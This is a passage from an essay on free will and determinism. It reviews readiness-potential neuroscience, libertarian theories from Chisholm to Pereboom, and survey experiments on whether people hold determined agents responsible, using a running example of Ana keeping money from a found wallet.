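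Many researchers now doubt that the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision. On one rival account, brain activity drifts at random, and a movement starts when it crosses a threshold. To see the potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Since every recording ends with a crossing, the average rises smoothly towards it, even if nothing in particular happened when the rise began. Lining up recordings this way can also create false patterns. Schurger (2026), in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, found that a reported link with breathing arose only because breathing and the potential are both tied to the moment of movement.

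Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the early build-up coincides with awareness of preparing to move. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they felt like it. On some trials a tone sounded before the students pressed, and they had to hold off and say whether they had already been preparing to press. The analysis used the 20 students who showed a clear readiness potential.

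Brain activity before the tone was about the same whether participants answered yes or no. A clear build-up appeared only when the tone came too late for them to stop, which happened on about a quarter of the trials with a tone. Gavenas and colleagues think some earlier studies found a link with awareness because they mixed these late trials with the rest.

They then simulated several explanations. If the build-up began with an unconscious decision, it should have been stronger when people said they had been preparing, but it was not. Random drift matched the results if people based their answers on whether the activity rose or fell just after the tone. The other models also fit if the answers depended on a different brain signal, so the result is not decisive. One candidate for this signal is a rhythm over the brain's motor area, which was weaker before the tone when people said they had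 been preparing.

Other recent work also gives the readiness potential a smaller role. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) draws on five earlier experiments to argue that the potential contributes to people's reports of their intentions, and sometimes triggers those reports, but does not cause the intention or the action. According to *The performance of mind*, Libet's volunteers consciously decided to move when they agreed to the task, before the potential began, and only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

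In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) told 49 people to collect colourful balloons for a party. Sometimes people could choose between two colours (a free choice), and sometimes only one was available (a forced choice). They pressed the same key as soon as they had decided. A signal over the back of the head built up as they decided, and it built up faster when they decided faster. It did not differ reliably between free and forced choices. The readiness potential looked more like a late gate for the hand movement than like the decision itself.

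People also have no reason to care whether they press a key at one moment or another. Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* describes an experiment by Maoz and colleagues (2019) in which people pressed a button to choose between two organisations. Sometimes their choice decided which one received $1,000, and sometimes they knew that each would get $500 whatever they pressed. A readiness potential came before the meaningless choices but not before the meaningful ones. The evidence is mixed, since Fong and colleagues cite studies in which deliberate actions had the larger potential. But Ana's choice, with 300 euros and somebody else's loss at stake, is much more like the meaningful choices than like anything Libet's volunteers did.

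## What libertarians would add to the chain

Even if Ana's desires and decision do move her hand, libertarians think something is missing. They accuse soft determinists of taking the hard determinist's chain of causes and calling it free. A fair test of this charge is to ask what libertarians would add to the chain, and whether that addition would do what mental causes cannot.

### Chisholm's staff

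One answer is that the chain lacks the person. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) considers a man who shoots someone. If a second man had forced the shooter's finger onto the trigger, or hypnotised him into firing, the shooter could not have prevented the shot and would not be responsible for it. Chisholm thinks the same is true if the shooter's own beliefs and desires caused the shot. He compares a weak-willed man who gives in to "the flood of desire" to a badly built dam that breaks in a flood. Given the flood and the dam, nothing else could have happened, and Chisholm thinks the man is no more responsible than the dam.

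Nobody would be responsible for a shot that nothing caused, either. Chisholm concludes that at least one event in a responsible act is caused by the agent rather than by another event.

Chisholm illustrates this with Aristotle's example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles. In each of these steps, one event causes another. But in his view, the man himself causes one of the brain events, and nothing causes him to cause it. Philosophers now call this agent causation. Chisholm says it gives us a power some people would attribute only to God, since "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved".

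Chisholm argues that people make many things happen without knowing it. Someone who picks up a staff also moves air particles and perhaps a shadow. On his view, Ana can likewise make one of her nerve cells fire even though she knows nothing about them.

Chisholm finds another objection harder. If Ana did nothing first to cause the brain event, how does her causing it differ from its just happening? He can say only that in one case she caused it and in the other she did not. He adds that causation between events is no clearer, since it is just as hard to say how one event causing another differs from one simply coming before the other. But with events we can vary the cause and see what happens to the effect. Ana is at the bus stop whether she keeps the money or leaves it, so we cannot test her influence this way.

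The comparison with the second man is also weaker than it looks, because the desires of the man who fires are not another agent acting on him.

Chisholm thinks desires can influence action, or in Leibniz's phrase, "incline without necessitating". His example is an official who would never ask for a bribe, because his desire for money does not compel him to seek one, but who could not bring himself to stop somebody from leaving $10,000 behind his garage. Ana may similarly be someone who would never pick a pocket but cannot leave found money alone. If so, Chisholm's own standard would excuse her for the theft, unless she was responsible for becoming like that.

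### Velleman's missing agent

In a 1992 paper, David Velleman raised the related worry that in Davidson's chain from desire and belief to bodily movement, the person seems to be only the place where these events happen. Velleman thought that in a full-blooded action, reasons influence the agent, who then forms an intention and carries it out. In *Agency*, Wallace quotes Velleman's description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

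Velleman looked for a mental state that does what we expect the agent to do, which includes judging between competing motives and reinforcing one of them. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. People can disown most of their desires, but not this one, because someone who asks whether to go on acting for reasons is already looking for a reason. So this motive can play the agent's part in a chain made up entirely of events, without agent causation.

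Velleman allowed that weak-willed actions fall short of full-blooded agency, and Ana's theft may be one of them. If her desire to act on the best reasons inclined her to return the wallet but was outweighed, then in Velleman's sense she did not fully participate in taking the money. That is awkward for compatibilists who want to blame her. They could answer that she first persuaded herself that the owner could spare the money, so that her desire to act on the best reasons came to support taking it.

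In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom tests Velleman's answer on Ralph, a character invented by the philosopher Mark Balaguer. Ralph wants to move to New York to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, and he wants just as strongly to stay in Mayberry and marry Robbi Anna. His reasons for each are equally good, yet he just decides to go to New York. A desire to act on the best reasons cannot have settled his choice, since neither set of reasons was the best. Pereboom admits that determinists can reply that exact ties hardly ever occur, and that people can break them with something like a mental throw of dice.

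Wallace objects instead that a part of someone's mind that stands in for the agent is still not the agent. Jennifer Hornsby goes further in *Agency and Alienation*, arguing that we should give up the search for a stand-in. She imagines Jane receiving a complete account of the nerve impulses behind an arm movement, with no mention of the person they occur in. Jane will find nobody in it who raises an arm. Hornsby thinks an action is already a person doing something, so we should explain raising an arm by a human being's capacity to do so at will.

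None of this gives libertarians an advantage yet. If a chain of events leaves out the agent, it does so whether or not the events are determined. And if human beings act by using their capacities, determinism does not obviously prevent them from doing so.

### Kane's businesswoman

Robert Kane thinks libertarians do not need agent causes. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) concedes that doing what one wants, for reasons and without coercion, is a real freedom that determined people could have. But he thinks we also want to be the ultimate creators of some of our own purposes. On his view, an act determined by a settled character can still be free if earlier, undetermined choices helped to form that character. He calls these earlier choices "self-forming actions".

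In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She believes she should stop and get help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that such a conflict creates chaos in the brain, which magnifies tiny undetermined events among the nerve cells. One network of cells carries her moral reasons and another her ambitious ones. Each is a source of noise for the other, and she decides when one of them reaches a threshold in spite of the noise.

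Kane argues that noise of this kind does not cancel responsibility. In his example, a husband arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass table, meaning to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves make the force of the blow uncertain, so the table might survive. If it breaks, he cannot plausibly blame chance, because he tried to break it and succeeded despite the indeterminism, which was only an obstacle.

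The husband was trying to do only one thing, while the businesswoman is trying to do two. Kane says that whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts at that moment. In *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, he contrasts this with a man who means to press the button for black coffee but, because of an undetermined event in his brain, presses the one for coffee with cream. The man could have done otherwise and nothing determined his mistake, but it was not a free act. Free will requires that a person could have acted voluntarily, intentionally and rationally in more than one way. Philosophers often call this ability plural voluntary control.

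If Ana's minute at the bus stop was a self-forming action, her debt, her wish to be honest and her weighing of the two played the same roles as in the compatibilist's account. The libertarian adds only the noise to the chain. Kane himself says that libertarian freedom presupposes the compatibilist kind.

### A thousand replays

According to Čeč, critics complain that people have too little control over undetermined decisions like these, or that such decisions are matters of chance or have no explanation. If Ana's past left both choices open, as it would on James's view, it looks like luck that she turned out to be the thief.

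In 2000, van Inwagen illustrated the problem by extending the kind of replay that James had imagined. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes his example, in which Alice must either lie or tell the truth and the universe repeatedly returns to the moment before she decides. After 1,001 replays, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. A fair coin tossed that often would come out at least this uneven about two times in three. Van Inwagen thinks that as the replays add up, we become convinced that what Alice does in the next one will be a matter of chance. But the next replay starts exactly as the original did, so her original choice was a matter of chance too.

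The difficulty remains even if one motive is stronger than the other. If Ana kept the money in 700 of 1,000 replays and returned it in 300, her debt might explain why she kept it so often, but not why she kept it in any particular replay.

Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very long series of replays. The proportion in which Alice lies might settle somewhere between none and all, she might make the same choice every time, or the proportion might keep changing and never settle. The first result makes us think of dice or coins, but the other two look no more like control. If Alice lied every time, we would suspect that something determined her to. If the proportion kept changing, she could not be steering it, since she would remember nothing of the earlier replays. So the statistics may matter less than the assumption that everything about Alice is the same each time.

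Van Inwagen still believes that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out, and he concludes that free will is a mystery. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo similarly argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish their undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as free.

Kane can reply that the businesswoman succeeds through her own effort, while a random device does not try to do anything, so her choice is not an accident like the wrong coffee. But a man might push at two jammed doors at once, knowing that only one will open. Whichever door opens, he opens it on purpose, but he does not control which one it is. The businesswoman seems to be in the same position, and we praise or blame her for which of the two things she does.

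### The agent who disappears

Pereboom thinks luck is only a sign of a deeper problem. Suppose a woman's moral motives favour one decision and her selfish motives favour another, with equal strength. Her motives make the two decisions equally likely, so they do not settle which one she will make. If only events can be causes, as Kane's theory assumes, nothing else about her can settle it. Pereboom says the agent "disappears" because she does not settle the decision when we expect her to. He says the same problem arises when one decision is more likely than the other, because making a decision likely does not settle it.

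Defenders of event causes have several replies. Balaguer says that Ralph does the choosing in every replay, and that nobody could want more control over a torn decision. Randolph Clarke suggests that making the decision settles the matter. Pereboom answers that, on these theories, control over a decision consists in causing it, and the decision does not cause itself. Mele points out that people, not their intentions, sink free throws. Pereboom accepts this way of speaking, but he asks which events make it true that the person settled the matter, and thinks the gap then reappears.

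Mele (2024), in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*, criticises Pereboom's argument, focusing on the idea of settling. *The Limits of Event-Causal Libertarianism* (2018) also argues that the objection fails against a minimal version of the view.

People whose actions are determined do better on Pereboom's test. He says that someone settles whether an action occurs if her reasons cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. Ana passes because her reasons led to the theft, and without them nothing at the bus stop would have made her take the money. Pereboom still denies that she deserves blame, but he bases this on the source argument, not on the claim that the agent is missing.

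### Bringing the agent back

Agent causation would let Ana herself settle what her motives left open. Timothy O'Connor argues in *Agent causation* that an agent's reasons can still explain her actions on this view. In Clarke's version, the agent and her reasons cause the decision together. Pereboom agrees that such an agent's choice need not be a matter of luck. Ana's past is the same whether she keeps the money or returns it, but she uses her power differently in each case, and her control consists in that use. Van Inwagen disagrees, arguing that a thousand replays of an agent-caused decision would look just like the replays of Alice's.

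Pereboom's main objection to agent causation comes from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, undetermined agents would have to break them whenever they acted, or else always happen to do what the laws required. Probabilistic laws don't help much. If the physical part of each of many possible actions has a probability of 0.32, we should expect about 32 percent of those actions to occur. But if agents rather than the laws settle each case, it would be a wild coincidence for their free choices to match that figure. Agent causes may be possible, but we have no sign of the departures from physical law that we would expect them to produce.

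Compatibilists can also accept agent causes. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have proposed that people cause their actions as agents even when earlier events determine them to do so. Their view includes the agent Velleman wanted. If Chisholm's objection was that the chain lacked a person who acts, then on this view a determined chain can contain one.

Helen Steward would deny this. In a 2012 book, she argues that agents settle things by acting, and that they could not do so if the past had already settled everything. On this view, a determined Ana does not act at all, so she does not take the notes freely or unfreely, and both soft and hard determinists are wrong about her. Pereboom replies that determined people can still make a difference, since it is often true that they would have acted differently if their reasons had been different. Another objection to Steward's view is that if physicists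 established determinism, she would have to conclude that nobody had ever picked up a wallet or posted a letter. Most people would sooner conclude that acting does not require an open future. Steward could answer that we are more certain that people act than anyone could be that determinism is true.

### Where the charge rebounds

| Account of Ana's decision | What causes it | Does the distant past guarantee it? | What settles which way it goes? |
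|---|---|---|---|
| Soft determinism | Her desires, beliefs and weighing | Yes | Those same causes |
| Kane's libertarianism | The same mental causes, with noise between two efforts | No | Nothing beyond the efforts and the noise |
| Chisholm's libertarianism | Ana herself, whom her desires incline | No | Ana |

Some libertarians complain that desires and beliefs are only links in a causal chain. Making the links indeterministic does not answer this complaint, so it applies equally to the view of any event-causal libertarian who makes it. Kane has a better defence, because he accepts the compatibilist's mental causes and objects only that the past was already sufficient for them. His indeterminism removes that objection. But he can point to no extra act or effort that would make the undetermined Ana deserve blame when the determined Ana does not, only to the fact that her choice might have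 gone the other way.

Chisholm and O'Connor are less open to this objection because they do add something to the chain, though they still need to give evidence that it exists. Some other libertarians, such as Carl Ginet, reject the chain because they hold that free actions have no causes. Pereboom objects that Ginet still says the agent makes the action happen, which sounds like causing it.

Pereboom used to argue that making an action's causes indeterministic could never, by itself, give anyone more control. He says that Christopher Franklin persuaded him otherwise. If an agent cause lacks the control needed for basic desert when the past determines what she does, but has it when the past does not, then indeterminism makes the difference. So on Pereboom's view indeterminism might matter, but only if there is an agent, over and above her desires and beliefs, who can make use of it.

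## How people judge determined agents in experiments

Libertarians and hard determinists agree that Ana would not deserve blame if her actions were determined, and often add that most people would say the same. Kane writes that ordinary people "have to be talked out of this natural incompatibilism" by clever philosophers. Compatibilists also say that common sense supports their view, which William Lycan calls "the only position rationally available to impartial observers". In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) collected such claims and noted that nobody had tested them systematically.

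Their experiments and later ones also bear on mental causes, because researchers can keep the determinism in a story the same, change what the story says about a character's reasons, and see whether participants' verdicts change.

### A predicted robbery and two wallets

Nahmias and colleagues described a deterministic scenario instead of asking about determinism directly, because they found that many people take the word to mean the opposite of free will. In the scenario, a supercomputer works out the whole future from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. The participants were undergraduates who had not studied free will. Most thought the scenario was impossible, so the researchers told them to suppose that it was real.

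In other versions the computer predicts that Jeremy will save a child from a burning building or go jogging. Different students answered each question.

| What Jeremy does | Does he act of his own free will? | Does he deserve blame or praise? | Could he have chosen otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs the bank | 76% yes | 83% yes | 67% yes |
| Saves the child | 68% yes | 88% yes | 62% no |
| Goes jogging | 79% yes | Not asked | 57% no |

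Most students thought that Jeremy saved the child freely and deserved praise, though most of those asked whether he could have chosen otherwise said he could not. This fits Wolf's view that someone must have been able to do otherwise to deserve blame, but not to deserve praise.

The students may have noticed only that a computer had predicted the act, not that earlier events had made it inevitable. To address this worry, the researchers wrote a second story, very close to Ana's. In a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values, identical twins grow up in different families. The selfish Jerksons raise Fred to value money above all else, and the kindly Kindersons raise Barney to value honesty. Each twin finds a wallet holding $1,000 and the owner's identification, with nobody around. After deliberating, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it, each because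 of his own beliefs and values.

Here 76 percent of participants said that both twins acted of their own free will, and the same proportion said that both could have done otherwise. Sixty percent thought Fred deserved blame and 64 percent thought Barney deserved praise. The story mentions each man's values, beliefs and deliberation, so the mental causes are easy to see. It is less clear about determinism, because a reader could suppose that Fred's values strongly inclined him to keep the money but did not guarantee that he would.

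Nahmias and colleagues concluded that most people did not give the answers incompatibilists had predicted. They did not claim to have shown that people are compatibilists, but they thought the result put the burden of proof on anyone who, like Kant, calls compatibilism a "wretched subterfuge".

### Universe A

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, his decision had to happen. Universe B is similar, except that the past does not completely cause human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided on something else. Over 90 percent of the students thought that our universe is more like B.

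Some students then read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. He sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. Of these students, 72 percent said that Bill was fully morally responsible. Of the students asked instead whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 percent said no. The two majority answers contradict each other, since Bill lives in Universe A. When students read a shorter story, in which Bill stabs his family to death to be with his secretary, 50 percent thought he could be fully responsible.

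Nichols and Knobe suggest that most people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but that anger at Bill stops them from applying it. As evidence that small details can affect anger, they describe a game in which players could penalise someone who had failed to cooperate. Players knew the offenders only by number. They chose harsher penalties if they had already drawn an offender's number from an envelope than if they were about to draw it, though the number gave them no information about the person.

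Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, doubt that anger explains the contradiction. Many people give compatibilist answers even about harmless actions such as Jeremy's jogging. In a 2012 study, patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion still gave compatibilist answers. A meta-analysis of 30 studies found that any effect of emotion was far too small to explain the gap between Bill's case and the general question.

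The two questions also differ in whether they describe mental causes. Bill's story includes what he wanted, what he knew about the house and how he planned the fire. The general question doesn't mention anyone's desires or plans, so people answering it may think only of the long chain of causes behind every decision.

### The same determinism in two vocabularies

In 2007 Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran tested this difference more directly. They described people whose actions were determined, explaining the causes in psychological terms to some participants and in neurological terms to others. Björnsson reports in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency* that participants were quite willing to hold people responsible when the causes were described psychologically and more reluctant when they were described neurologically.

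If determinism alone made people withhold responsibility, the wording should not have mattered, because the past settles Ana's decision just as firmly whether we describe it as a conclusion she reached or as a pattern of firing nerve cells. Nahmias takes such results to show that people fear a world in which their thoughts make no difference to what they do. Descriptions of nerve cells make them think of such a world, much as the exclusion argument does for some philosophers. So mental causes seem to matter to people's judgments of responsibility.

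However, a psychological description may not be enough to reassure people. In *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves used stories that stress what determinism rules out. In the determined versions, a person could have acted differently only if something beforehand had been different, while in the undetermined versions, the person could have acted differently with everything beforehand the same. Some of the determined stories described causes in the brain and others did not. The actions ranged from walking a dog to murdering a stranger. The researchers included murder partly to see whether this emphasis would lead to incompatibilist answers even about shocking crimes, which earlier studies had found to encourage compatibilist ones. As they had predicted, people's answers were largely incompatibilist.

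### Do people think that determined minds do nothing?

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, proposed that people who deny responsibility in Universe A have usually misread determinism as bypassing, the idea that people's mental states make no difference to what they do. If so, they are imagining a different world from the one described, and they are right to deny responsibility there, as compatibilists would too.

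To test this, Murray and Nahmias used Universe A and another determined universe, C, which restarts repeatedly from the same conditions with the same laws, so that everything happens the same way each time. Some participants answered general questions about one of the universes. Others judged Bill in Universe A or Jill, who steals a necklace in Universe C. All of them rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 6. Three statements were about free will, moral responsibility and deserving blame. The other four were about bypassing, including that people's wants have "no effect" on how they are caused to act and that people lack control over their actions.

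The more strongly participants agreed with the bypassing statements, the less free and responsible they tended to think people were. The correlation was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation.

People answering the general questions also judged the two universes differently. Murray and Nahmias used a technique called mediation analysis to find out whether bypassing explained the difference. The analysis has four steps:

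1. Check that the universe people read about predicts their answers about responsibility.
2. Check that it predicts their answers about bypassing.
3. Check that answers about bypassing predict answers about responsibility.
4. Take the answers about bypassing into account, and see whether the universe still helps to predict answers about responsibility.

If the universe described to participants no longer helps predict their judgments of responsibility at the last step, its effect on those judgments may have worked through bypassing. The data met the condition at each of the four steps.

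In a second study, the researchers added a passage saying that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions. People then attributed more freedom and responsibility, as the bypassing hypothesis predicts. But Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, point out that for Universe A, the passage reduced bypassing judgments only from 66 to 49 percent. About half the participants still agreed that mental states have no effect, even though they had just read the opposite. If participants had only misread the first description, such a plain correction should have changed more of their answers.

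### Which judgment comes first

Rose and Nichols point out that a mediation analysis assumes that judgments about bypassing lead to judgments about responsibility, though the same data may fit the reverse order equally well. They give the example of a wet road, which lets us predict that it has rained but does not cause the rain. Murray and Nahmias later tested the reverse order on their own data and found that it also passed the test.

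The table sets out both orders, along with a third possibility that Björnsson proposes.

| Model | What the description of Universe A does first | What people then do |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Makes people think that mental states have no effects | Conclude that nobody is free or responsible |
| Incompatibilist | Makes people think that nobody is free or responsible | Agree that mental states have no effects |
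| Björnsson's | Makes earlier causes stand out as the explanation of what people do | Deny responsibility, and agree that mental states have no effects of their own |

Rose and Nichols tested the first two models on 60 people, who read about Universes A and B and then answered the same seven questions about one of them. On the bypassing model, the universe affects judgments of freedom only through judgments about bypassing. Once we know what someone thinks about bypassing, knowing which universe they judged should not help us predict what they think about freedom. It did help, so the model did not fit. The incompatibilist model predicts that the universe will not help us predict judgments about bypassing once we know what someone thinks about freedom and responsibility. That model fitted well.

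A sample of 60 is small, and the test compares only the models that somebody has thought of. But a second finding also counts against a simple misreading. If people confused determinism with bypassing in general, they should think that causes of every kind lose their effects in a determined world. Knobe found instead that people still expect a computer's output in such a world to depend on programs and data, and facial expressions to depend on emotions.

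Rose and Nichols looked for the same contrast in another experiment. They recruited 158 people and kept the 95 who passed both comprehension questions. Each participant read about a determined universe, rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and said whether the event in question happens there at all.

| Statement about the determined universe | Average agreement | Does this kind of event happen there? |
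|---|---|---|
| When people make decisions, what they think and want has no effect on what they do | 4.75 | 53% said that people make decisions |
| When people solve maths problems, the numbers they add have no effect on their answers | 3.50 | 88% said that people add numbers |
| The earth's shaking has no effect on whether trees fall over | 2.00 | 100% said that trees fall over |

Nearly half the people asked about decisions denied that anyone makes decisions in a determined universe, and they were more likely to agree that thoughts and wants have no effect. Rose and Nichols suggest that many people think decisions are undetermined by nature. On this view, people who agree with a bypassing statement mean that no real decisions occur. Steward argues that nobody acts in a determined world, so she would think these people nearly right.

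The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because the numbers in a maths problem are not mental states. A closer parallel would have been to ask whether people's thoughts about the numbers affect their answers.

### An effect of one's own

Björnsson and Karl Persson think that we hold people responsible for something when we see their motives as a significant part of its explanation. Which of the contributing factors we treat as the explanation depends on our interests. When lightning burns down a house, most people say that the lightning caused the fire, but a fire engineer might blame the lack of a lightning rod. In everyday life, we explain Ana's theft by what she wanted and how little she cared about the owner. A story about a chain of causes going back to the start of the universe makes her motives look like one more link, so we stop treating them as the explanation.

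Someone thinking this way might agree that Ana's desires "had no effect", meaning only that they added nothing independent of earlier causes. That follows from determinism, so agreeing need not be a misunderstanding.

To find out what people meant by "no effect", Björnsson repeated the experiment about Universe A and Bill, keeping the 155 participants who passed an accuracy check. He added a statement that contradicts bypassing: when earlier events cause an action, they typically do so by affecting what the person believes and wants, which in turn causes the person to act. Of the 155 participants, 122 agreed at least slightly. If "no effect" meant to them what Murray and Nahmias intended, those who agreed with the bypassing statements should have rejected this one. Instead, they were slightly more likely to accept it, with a correlation of 0.25.

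In a second experiment, 109 participants each judged either Universe A or Universe B. There was no significant correlation between the two kinds of statement. About 77 percent of the universe's effect on responsibility judgments was not mediated by judgments about bypassing. Björnsson also asked participants whether people in these universes believe things about their situation and decide on that basis. Models in which participants accepted the bypassing statements because they denied this did not fit the data, which counts against Rose and Nichols's suggestion about decisions.

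Some participants may tend to agree with whatever they read, which could partly explain why they accepted both statements. Even so, these results make it hard to maintain that most people who deny responsibility in a determined world think desires there have no effects. Björnsson thinks incompatibilism is "probably a mistake, but not that simple a mistake". His account does not by itself show that it is a mistake. A hard determinist could say that the long view of Ana's act is more accurate, and that the everyday view leaves out most of the causes.

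### A book that fixes everything

Compatibilist answers might also come from confusion. Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan argued that many people who call determined agents free would call anyone free under any circumstances. They told participants about a book that lists all our decisions long before we make them and guarantees that we will make them regardless of our thoughts, beliefs, desires and plans. The book says that John will decide to kill his wife so that he can marry his lover, and he does. A substantial number of participants still judged John free and responsible.

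Andow and Cova reply that a compatibilist can agree with those participants. John resembles Frankfurt's Jones, whom Black would have forced to act if Jones had not decided to on his own. The book rules out any other outcome, but the story also gives John a motive, which may be what actually led him to act.

In one experiment, 89 people considered both the book story, about John, and the story of Bill in Universe A. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for freedom and responsibility was 4.62 for Bill and 3.27 for John. People's views about bypassing in Bill's case predicted their judgments of Bill much better than their judgments of John did. Only 9 percent thought both that the book bypassed John's mental states and that he was free and responsible.

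Andow and Cova then gave another 86 people a version that made the bypassing explicit. In it, the book's magical powers force people to act against their will, and deep down John does not want to kill his wife. The average rating fell to 2.35, and only five people called him free and responsible and also agreed that his mental states were bypassed.

These results show that few people attribute freedom unconditionally. They are weaker evidence that people accept Frankfurt's point about alternatives, because the new story changes the causal role of John's mind and also makes him a victim of force, whom nearly everyone would excuse whatever their theory of free will.

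### What people get wrong about determinism

Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, go further and doubt that answers to such stories show anything about compatibilism. (Samuel Murray is not the Dylan Murray who worked with Nahmias.) They gave each of 556 people one of seven stories from earlier studies and tested them for bypassing, fatalism and a third error they call intrusion, which is reading undetermined choices into a determined world. Someone makes this error by agreeing, for example, that there was a slight chance Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank even if the laws of nature and everything before his decision had been exactly the same.

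The table gives the error rates for three of the stories and for all seven together. The story about Jim comes from the study by Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves.

| Story | Bypassing | Fatalism | Intrusion | All three errors | Average free will rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe A | 85% | 97% | 56% | 39% | 3.43 |
| Jeremy and the supercomputer | 58% | 75% | 67% | 38% | 5.25 |
| Jim, who could act differently only if the past were different | 54% | 64% | 64% | 31% | 4.72 |
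| All seven stories | 69% | 82% | 55% | 34% | Not given |

Only 16 of the 556 people avoided all three errors. Among people who did not make the intrusion error, the average free will rating was 2.69 for those who made the bypassing error and 4.16 for those who did not. Among people who made the intrusion error, the average was about 5.3 with or without the bypassing error. So some apparent compatibilists may have called Jeremy free because they thought, contrary to the story, that his choice was still open.

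Whether some of these answers are errors, however, depends on the philosophical question at issue. One bypassing item says that it is "not up to Jeremy" whether he robs the bank. The Consequence Argument concludes the same, so van Inwagen's answer would count as an error if he applied that conclusion to Jeremy. Murray and colleagues reply that in earlier work, agreement with this item correlated closely with agreement that what Jeremy wants and believes has no effect on what he does. But Björnsson's experiments suggest that "no effect" is ambiguous.

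One of the intrusion items has the opposite problem, because a compatibilist such as Vihvelin might accept it. The item is the statement that, at the moment Jeremy decided to rob the bank, it was open to him to choose not to. The clearest mistake is to agree with the fatalist that Jeremy would have robbed the bank no matter what he tried to do.

The wording of the stories may encourage such mistakes. Jim's story compares the universe to a train moving down the tracks and describes everything in his life as "in the cards", which sounds more like fate than like a chain of causes that includes his own reasoning.

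The answers also vary between samples. The average free will rating for Jim's case was 3.02 in the original study, well below the 4.72 in the table. For Universe A, 51 percent of the new participants thought that people could be responsible, compared with 14 percent in 2007, though the original question asked about *full* responsibility. The early samples may have been very small. Murray and colleagues report 21 participants for Jeremy's robbery and 19 for Universe A, although Björnsson reports just over 40 for each Universe A question.

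Knobe (2025) argues in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that researchers should stop treating strange answers as a sign that their materials are faulty. If people said in a survey that abortion sends the fetus's soul to hell, we might think they were badly wrong, but we would have learned what they believe. He thinks people likewise do hold a very strong form of incompatibilism, on which ordinary human agency would break down in a determined world. For example, they think someone in such a world could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist.

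Replying to Knobe's post, Samuel Murray objects that many people also contradict themselves, saying both that a person will do something no matter what and that there is a slight chance he will not. Murray concludes that most people have no concept of determinism for researchers to measure. Knobe agrees about the contradictions but thinks that people are drawn to both sides, as philosophers are, without being troubled by the conflict. Neither claims to have decisive evidence.

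If Knobe is right, incompatibilists have many allies, but these allies mistakenly believe that Ana's act did not depend on what she believed and valued. D'Holbach and Kant did not make this mistake, and their arguments do not depend on it.

### Common sense as evidence

After two decades of experiments, neither Kane nor Lycan can claim general agreement. Participants in Björnsson's first experiment rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 2.37 for people in general and 3.58 for Bill, and individual answers varied widely. Compatibilists can still say that many people hold a particular determined person responsible when they can see the reasons he acted on. Incompatibilists can say that many people deny responsibility when they consider that the past made every decision inevitable. They can add that confusion about mental causes probably explains only part of this denial.

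Hard determinists have less at stake in these results than libertarians do, because they think our ordinary practice of blaming people is a mistake and so should expect people to make it.

The survey questions also do not distinguish basic desert, the kind of responsibility philosophers mainly dispute, from other kinds. A participant who blames Fred might want him to suffer for keeping the money, or might only want him and others like him to return the next wallet they find, which a hard determinist could also want.

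It is also unclear whom researchers should ask. Students who have never studied free will may not see what determinism implies. But Nahmias and colleagues point out that explaining its implications means giving students one side's arguments, with premises that the other side rejects. The students' answers would then partly reflect how persuasive the teaching was.

Survey results don't affect whether the source argument is valid, but they could weaken the claim that one of its premises is too obvious to need defending. Strawson reported that nearly all his students accepted the Basic Argument, in which responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the character behind it. Yet 60 percent of the students who judged Fred blamed him, even though his values came entirely from his genes and his upbringing by the Jerksons.

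## Whether the two views differ in more than words

A soft determinist and a hard determinist could talk about Ana's theft for a long time before they disagreed. Both can accept that:

- Her childhood and the closure of the firm she worked for helped to bring the theft about, and she controlled neither.
- Her beliefs, desires and weighing led to her decision, and the notes would have stayed in the wallet if she had decided to leave them.
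- Given the past and the laws of nature, she was going to decide as she did.
- She knew that taking the money was wrong, and nobody threatened or tricked her.
- The threat of punishment can deter people like her, but not people like Ben, the compulsive thief.

The soft determinist then says that Ana acted of her own free will, and the hard determinist says that she did not. James complained that soft determinists were playing with a word. The two sides agree on so much else that a reader may naturally suspect both of playing with a word.

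### Banning the term

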